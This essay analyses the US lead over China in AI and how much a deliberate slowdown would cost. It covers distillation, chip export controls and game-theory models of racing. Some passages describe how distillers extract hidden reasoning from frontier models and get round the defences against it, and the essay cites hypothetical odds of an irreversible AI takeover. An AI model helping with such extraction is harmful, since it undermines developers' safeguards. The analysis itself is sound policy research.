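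In public, Chinese officials reject the charge. The embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but found no written instruction for companies to distil American models.

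Anthropic also faces a charge of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) compares its complaint with its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic says.

### Copied methods, bought data and Chinese talent

A follower can learn a lot without using a rival's model. It knows from the leader's success that an approach works, and it can often reconstruct the details from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though its figure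 for o1 is a guess.

A developer that reaches a capability later can need much less compute to do so. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. A developer seven months behind would then need between a fifth and an eleventh of the compute the leader used, which could offset most of the American advantage in compute.

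But the estimate overlaps with distillation, because developers probably trained some of the models in the data on stronger models' answers. Adding the two savings would count part of the effect twice. American companies also use better methods to build their next model, so those methods help China catch up with last year's frontier more than with this year's. Epoch AI adds that even a developer that learned every new method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model using it, while the leader kept improving.

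Followers can also buy training data more cheaply by waiting. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks whose results can be checked automatically. ChinaTalk reports that frontier companies pay a premium for the newest environments, and that sellers often offer them more widely at far lower prices some months later. According to Qian, Chinese companies buy this kind of specialised data partly because China's own industry for producing it is at a very early stage. More data comes from a grey market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's replies as training data. Nobody has separately estimated how much purchased data helps, but it is one reason ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

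China's own researchers account for much of the rest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese companies' published work. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, greatly reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. But China doesn't have more AI talent to draw on than the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year. The United States may be doing less well at attracting new people. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford HAI, reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017.

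Chinese engineers have good reason to economise on chips, but American companies can read their papers and use the same techniques on many more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that innovation favours the side with less compute. Abundant electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the chips and memory that China lacks.

### American chips, and the rules on obtaining them

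By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy them, smuggle them and rent them abroad.

Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In January 2026 the US government relaxed the rule for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

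Officials then approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If all of them bought the maximum, they would gain nearly as much compute as Huawei will produce this year. But Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Beijing had told companies to hold off and disliked the American conditions, which included sending the chips through the United States for testing. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits.

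Smuggling is hard to measure because investigators find only part of it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Trade records suggest the total is much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

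Renting computing capacity was the largest gap in the export rules. The Commerce Department used to advise that the rules didn't apply to companies selling computing capacity, because they ship nothing to the customer. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers, carrying the training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance also trained models in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

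The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule should cover any serious attempt. Renting small amounts at many linked sites won't avoid it, because the limit applies to linked data centres together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. Paying somebody else to train the model won't work either, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

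The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate the practice without one.

IFP's conversion gives a rough idea of what the rule could achieve. Losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by a little over a month. Losing all its American chips, which make up two-thirds of the total, would set it back by about five months. Companies that depend heavily on rented chips, such as Moonshot, would be set back by more than this average.

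### Limits on distillation

Export controls don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes, so American companies have had to defend themselves. Fudan University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped to found for safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as distillation.

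Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. It also says the measures may cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both results come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences.

Hiding the reasoning works best for tasks like maths problems, where a model trained on the answer alone learns little. It works less well for programming, because a customer can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. A Chinese developer can run the code, keep what passes the tests and train on that. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. To stop all of this, a company would have to restrict who can use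 its models, and it would lose honest customers as well.

### Whether the controls widen the lead

The best evidence for chip controls is that China can't yet replace what they block. China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 the US has also banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese factories supply the memory for only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making this year. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

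Enforcement has worked in at least one case. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese companies name the controls as a main constraint. Some of them may have said this to persuade Beijing to allow more imports, but that would still mean they wanted the chips.

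China has kept producing strong models despite four years of controls. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains this by arguing that controls affect any single training run less than they affect a country's AI work as a whole. A company can gather enough chips to train one impressive model and still be unable to serve its customers, run many experiments or train several models at once. Moonshot and DeepSeek both ran short of chips soon after successful launches, as this argument predicts. The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 also fit it, but they are too recent to show how well the November rule works.

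### Whether they speed up China's chip industry or harden the rivalry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued for years that selling China more chips would keep its developers on American technology. Huawei's sales lend some support to this argument, though it also served Nvidia's interests. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

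Huawei can gain share in a restricted market and still fall further behind. It is nearly doubling the number of chips it makes, yet Epoch AI expects those chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* blames Huawei chips for a delay in training DeepSeek's next model. It is also hard to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Beijing set up a fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the chip controls began, and has since spent nearly $100 billion on it, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. The controls have probably given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, while denying it the machines and memory to supply them. This favours the United States for the rest of this decade, but the effect after that is much harder to judge.

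Cutting off distillation might also push Chinese developers towards more original work. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned its AI division from distilling any other company's models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, but would hardly ever let it pull ahead. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers gave a similar warning. But neither had a way around the chip shortage, and original research needs more experiments than copying does.

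There is direct evidence that chip restrictions have made relations worse. SemiAnalysis reports that China responded to American restrictions by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart those exports. The Fudan University analysis calls chips the most practical test of both countries' sincerity in AI talks. It predicts that Beijing will refuse to rely on American chips for critical computing infrastructure, even when they are available, because Washington could cut off the supply.

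## Estimating what a slowdown would cost in lead

Chinese developers gain roughly half a year by following American ones, so a slower American frontier should leave them with less to copy. A month of American delay would then shorten the US lead by less than a month. The smaller that reduction, the longer the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

### A lead budget

A slowdown spends the lead, and a simple formula gives the amount:

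loss of lead = months lost by the leader × share of the follower's speed that is independent of the leader

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a US lead of six and a half months, which can be used to illustrate the effect of a slowdown. If American companies ran at half speed for a year, they would make six months of progress. If China's speed were unaffected, it would make a full year of progress and the lead would fall to half a month. If half of China's speed depended on the American frontier, that part of its speed would also be halved. China would then run at three-quarters of its normal speed and make nine months of progress, and the lead would fall to three and a half months.

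The table repeats the calculation for other starting leads. The shortest is the midpoint of the two to three months given in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and the longest is the top of the range for late 2026. A minus sign means China ends the year ahead.

| Lead at the start | All of China's speed is independent | Three-quarters | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
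| 2.5 months | −3.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 6.5 months | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 9 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

Anyone who accepts the Asia Society's estimate of the US lead should oppose a year at half speed unless nearly 60% of China's speed depends on the United States. But the evidence for that estimate includes a ranking of the most-used models on OpenRouter, which reflects price as much as ability. Broader capability tests show a longer lead.

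### How much of China's speed is its own

The figure of one half in the example was an assumption. The best support for it comes from ChinaTalk, which in December 2026 estimated how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It puts China six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't draft behind American ones. It also estimates that unreleased American models add about two months to the published lead.

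Those figures are distances, but calculating the budget requires China's speed. Suppose drafting always closes half the distance between the American frontier and the point Chinese developers would have reached alone. China is then always midway between the two, so its speed is the average of the American speed and its own unaided speed. If the American speed halves, China's falls by a quarter, as in the second version of the example.

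If drafting is instead worth a fixed six and a half months, China keeps its full speed until it catches up, however slow the leader is, and each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. Nobody has tested either assumption, but the first is more realistic when the gap is small, because a developer that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supports a figure near one half. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Together, these estimates imply that China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of its normal speed without a moving frontier to follow. This is only weak confirmation, because the group doesn't show how it arrived at a year and starts from the same facts about distillation as ChinaTalk does.

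The United States would lose more of its lead if its slowdown took time to affect Chinese developers. Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after a new American model, according to AI Under Heaven, so Chinese developers would spend the first part of a slowdown catching up with models that were already out. If they ran at full speed for five months and at three-quarters speed for the other seven, the United States would lose a little over four months of lead instead of three.

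Better defences against distillation would lengthen the American lead but also make it shrink faster during a slowdown. If drafting closes half the distance, blocking it completely would double the lead to about 13 months, but each month of American delay would then shorten it by a full month. If the United States halted altogether, it would lose its lead after 13 months with or without the defences. For a partial slowdown, the defences are clearly worth having, because after a year at half speed the United States would be seven months ahead instead of three and a half.

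### How many months the leader loses

The length of a delay seldom equals the progress lost. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial in an industry where Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is more than a fifth of a 6.5-month lead. But Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods.

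Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research applies again to each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly took over the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that these are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the legal waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

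A delay can also shrink one company's lead far more than the country's. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. This was presumably a lead over other American companies, which kept working. The national lead depends on whichever American company is in front, so if that company slows down alone, the country loses at most that company's lead over the next American one, which is often only a few months.

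### Limits on compute and methods

One of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers would limit developers' inputs or methods, such as how much compute they use or how much they automate AI research with AI. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

IFP estimates that a doubling of compute is worth only 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half their compute would therefore fall back 3.25 months once, and could then keep improving at their old rate as long as their compute kept growing. They have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers and would still have about eight times as much. If Chinese developers close half the distance by drafting behind American ones, the American lead would settle at nearly five months. If drafting is worth a fixed 6.5 months instead, the lead would settle at 3.25 months. If American developers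 gave up three-quarters of their compute, the lead would fall to 3.25 months in the first case and to nothing in the second.

These figures depend on the United States having a sixteenfold compute advantage. If the advantage were fivefold, the lowest published estimate, halving American compute would leave a lead of only about four months, not counting any gains Chinese developers made by copying.

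Light regulation would hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimated the burden of safety advocates' demands at 1 to 2%. If that came entirely out of American compute, it would shorten the lead by three days at most.

The lead lost by limiting the use of AI for research is harder to estimate. An AI Futures Project proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If companies typically hold models for two months before release, a model that old has been public for about seven months, and the best Chinese models are roughly as good. American researchers would then have far more compute than their Chinese rivals but no better AI assistants. A wait of 60 to 90 days would avoid most of that problem.

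### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose drafting is worth about six months to China. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might not change much. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen. It suggests that governments could combine limits on compute with release delays, which would recover some of the lead lost to the limits.

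The argument is weaker for the parts of drafting that don't need a released model, such as stealing secrets and talking to other researchers. A slowdown would also affect the market before it affected the technology. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for several months, and in that time their newest models could match the best American ones on sale. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

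ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as pacing, because development continues inside the companies. The delay gives testers more time with a finished model but gives alignment researchers no extra time before the next one.

### Whether the United States could pace alone

If each month of slowdown shortens the US lead by less than a month, the United States can regulate without first getting an agreement from China. ChinaTalk draws that conclusion, and *America First*, an essay written soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, reached a similar one with a different argument. It pointed out that some people say both that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down and that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing the public release of American models alone might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty.

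The two claims are compatible, because when the leader slows down, a follower that gets half its speed from the leader still gains ground, but more slowly than an independent one would. The essay describes its argument as speculation with little empirical grounding. It calls for someone to measure how much of each non-American release comes from the public capabilities of US models, which is close to the number missing from the lead budget.

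According to ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought have also set out ways for the United States to pace frontier development. Parrack relies on the American advantage in compute, which could let the country give up some of its lead and still have a good chance of rebuilding it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is often harsh about Anthropic, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

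The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, but thinks pacing at home is worthwhile even without one. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If it didn't, the United States would still have gained experience in running such a system, and could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The group expects pacing alone to gain about a year at most, compared with years or even decades from an agreement.

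Much also depends on whether Beijing would treat an American slowdown as an opportunity. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and that artificial general intelligence isn't their goal. A government with that aim has less reason to race to the frontier. It could still change its mind if the frontier came within reach, and DeepSeek's founder is already pursuing general intelligence regardless of the official plan.

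### Stolen weights and Chinese breakthroughs

The budget assumes that China progresses smoothly, but stealing the weights of the best American model would let China match that model as soon as it could run it. If the United States had slowed to half speed because it was six and a half months ahead, it would lose that lead, and slowing further would put it behind. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from secure against a determined government. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

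The risk of theft is also a reason to slow down. If a company races ahead with poor security, China may steal its best model soon after it is finished. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time models are superhuman. That depends on companies using the time to improve security, because postponing a release does not prevent theft by itself.

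A Chinese breakthrough would speed up the part of China's AI progress that doesn't depend on the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. AI Under Heaven judges that Chinese researchers already lead the world in research on making models more efficient.

In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Z.ai thought the gap might be widening. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

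However, they presumably judged the odds on the assumption that American companies would be moving at full speed. The odds would be better against a leader moving at half speed, and a remaining lead of three and a half months would leave little time to respond to a surprise. American companies could copy a published breakthrough, as they have with earlier Chinese methods, and apply it with more compute, but that would also take them some months.

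Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers depend on American companies for direction. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. Such dependence would slow a follower when the leader slowed, even if distillation were impossible. This dependence is much weaker now that everyone knows which kind of model to build.

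### When AI speeds up AI research

Models increasingly help build their successors, so a leader that slows down also gives up the faster progress its next models would have brought. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot's by 13.8. At half speed, Anthropic would have gained 12.5 fewer points over a year, and Moonshot would need nearly 11 months to gain that many. The simple budget counts this as six months because it uses the leader's full-speed rate of progress.

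The existing lead is also longer when measured in months at Moonshot's pace, which offsets part of the difference. But Anthropic would still lose the extra lead it was on course to build. The estimate is sensitive to scaling01's approximate score for one model, Mythos Preview. Without that score, Anthropic was improving by 18.1 points a year, and it would lose about eight months of lead at Moonshot's pace from the same slowdown.

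Chinese developers may also need less American help as their own models get better at research. In July, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run experiments faster. Chinese researchers would keep using and improving that tool during an American slowdown. A dependence of one half in 2026 could therefore be much lower by 2028, and the US would then lose more of its lead for each month it slowed.

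Compounding is also the main reason for wanting to slow down. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good around when AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Models will be more dangerous by then, but also more useful for safety research, so each extra month will be worth more. Some members think starting aggressive pacing today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

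Their disagreement matters because if the United States used three months of its lead in 2027 to slow models that turned out to be manageable, it would not have those months when it needed them most. But a government that waits may change its mind or notice the dangerous stage only after it has passed. The group's compromise is to start with a moderate slowdown now, mostly to learn how to run one.

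### Slowdowns that outlast their purpose

The worked example ends after a year, but real restrictions may last longer. With the United States at half speed, a lead of six and a half months lasts 26 months if half of China's speed depends on the United States, and 13 months if none of it does. A one-year slowdown that overran by a few months would leave some of the lead in the first case and none in the second.

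Speeding up again helps only if somebody notices in time that the lead is shrinking. Several methods broadly agree on the size of the gap, so Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, goes too far when he argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. But Epoch's range for Kimi K3 was about three to seven months behind, an uncertainty as large as the three and a half months of lead left in the example. The United States might find out that it had slowed for too long only when a Chinese company released the better model.

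Rules also create institutions, which are hard to abolish. IFP wants policies on automated AI research to avoid both creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused and systematically disadvantaging the more cautious countries. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this point, worrying that officials who judge each company's risk could use that power against a company they disliked. A compute limit, by contrast, would apply to every company equally.

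Delay does harm even if China never catches up. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown that continues after its safety work is finished would lead to preventable deaths.

### How large a lead is enough

In principle, a lead is large enough if it exceeds the time lost to the planned slowdown and leaves a margin for error. A year at half speed shortens the lead by three to six months. With another three or four months for measurement error, the required lead is roughly six to ten months, and the current lead is only just inside that range.

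Amodei has wished for an extra year or two. If none of China's speed depends on US progress, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to delay that long without falling behind, which is the lead Anthropic wants it to have by 2028. If half of China's speed depends on US progress, a lead of six to 12 months would be enough, not counting any safety margin.

It is less clear how much the extra time would help. In an explicitly hypothetical example, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which good regulation could reduce to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Even that large improvement would leave a terrible risk, which is why Lifland thinks no realistic lead is sufficient and wants an agreement with China.

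80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts." If every month counts, any slowdown would give up too much time, however large the lead.

People who couldn't tell Qian how large a US lead would be enough still wanted stricter export controls to enlarge it. She concluded from their policies that their answer was "the larger, the better". She thinks much of Washington reasons this way and that no lead will be large enough to satisfy it. She attributes this to fear of losing a race to China, which leads people to look beyond the capability gap to advantages China has elsewhere. She discusses six, of which talent, electricity and data are supposed to contribute directly to AI progress.

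On talent, she finds that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what leading American ones do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. A shortage of chips limits Chinese AI more than a shortage of power does.

China's supposed advantage in data is weaker still. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers. Chinese companies have little reason to share their data with each other, so developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute is also projected to fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026.

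Qian asks whether each of China's advantages could change the frontier during a slowdown. For talent and electricity, her answer is "not much". The test is sensible and gives good reason to set aside many alarming statistics. It works less well for a slowdown of several years, in which China could train more researchers and use its spare power to run large numbers of less efficient chips.

Her claim about Washington goes further than her evidence, which is a set of conversations from one trip. People who can't name a sufficient lead may not have thought about it. Some of their caution is also reasonable, because published estimates of the gap range from two or three months to 12 months, and a lead that seems comfortable today may be too small if AI research speeds up.

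It might be easier to agree on when a slowdown should end than on how large a lead must be before it starts. For instance, officials could decide in advance to return to full speed if the measured lead fell below four months. With a starting lead of six and a half months, this rule would have ended the slowdown in the worked example after about ten months if half of China's speed was dependent, and after five if none was.

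## Working out why racing could reduce safety effort

A lead gives American developers time for safety work, but a developer with a rival close behind may not use the time for that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race to superintelligence would shorten the time for alignment work and divert money from safety research. Game theory can show when this would happen even if every developer feared a disaster and acted sensibly.

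### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are short:

- Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins.
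- The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win.

At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At enmity 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It would choose one just below, because any further cut would add risk for nothing, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader whenever

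*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety above Δ/*e*, the follower overtakes it, and if it sets its safety lower, it runs extra risk without improving its chance of winning. So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. The follower chooses Δ/*e* − Δ, just low enough to stop the leader from being any more careful.

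| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

If complete safety would delay progress by 20 months (an invented figure), a lead of 0.3 is six months. At enmity 1, the leader spends all six months on safety, which matches Amodei's cap on how far democracies should slow down alone. At enmity 0.5, it can spend 12 months, twice its lead, because the follower also spends six.

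Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so the formula supports both Anthropic's wish for a longer lead and its critics' wish for less enmity. But these goals can conflict. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. In this model, as long as the United States is ahead, how careful American companies can be depends on how much Beijing minds an American win, not on how much Americans mind a Chinese one.

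### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before the size of the lead is known. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, so the race is safer. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by skipping safety entirely.

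| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

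More surprisingly, teams with no information are always safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less to gain from cutting corners, while a team that knows a rival is just behind has to cut them. If this were the only effect, publishing accurate estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models would make the race more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support the finding on the number of firms with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good.

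Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for racing. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, and it bears only part of the added risk. In Gan's example with three companies, a racing company will accept a month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the three would require if they decided together. When the companies race, they go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

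The contrast matters more than the percentages because the 75% is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example. Gan also leaves foreign competitors out of this model.

### Laggards who gamble, luck and regulation

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that the effect of a longer lead depends on the follower. In their model, countries choose between using a technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. But a hostile follower that is fairly close takes the risk, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

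China is a capable follower, and its relations with the United States are bad. On this account, a policy that lengthens the American lead a little could make Chinese developers more reckless, while one that lengthens it a lot could make them stop trying to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for the first effect. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, the behavior of volunteers in a game is weak evidence of how a government or a company with a safety team would act.

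Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. An advantage of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* rises without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches the 100% assumed in the original model.

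More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Luck also changes whether countries should know each other's capabilities. Countries that learn how they compare may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety effort drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than each country knowing only its own. Published measurements of the lead are therefore more likely to help than to harm if breakthroughs in AI remain hard to predict.

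Wrong information can do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Han and co-authors use a simpler race to study regulation in *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them and work faster, and only those who ignore them risk disaster. An example shows why a rule isn't always useful. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, as in a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), and the prize is worth proportionally more the sooner somebody wins it. Two safe developers each expect half the prize, while two unsafe ones each expect 0.75 of it, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

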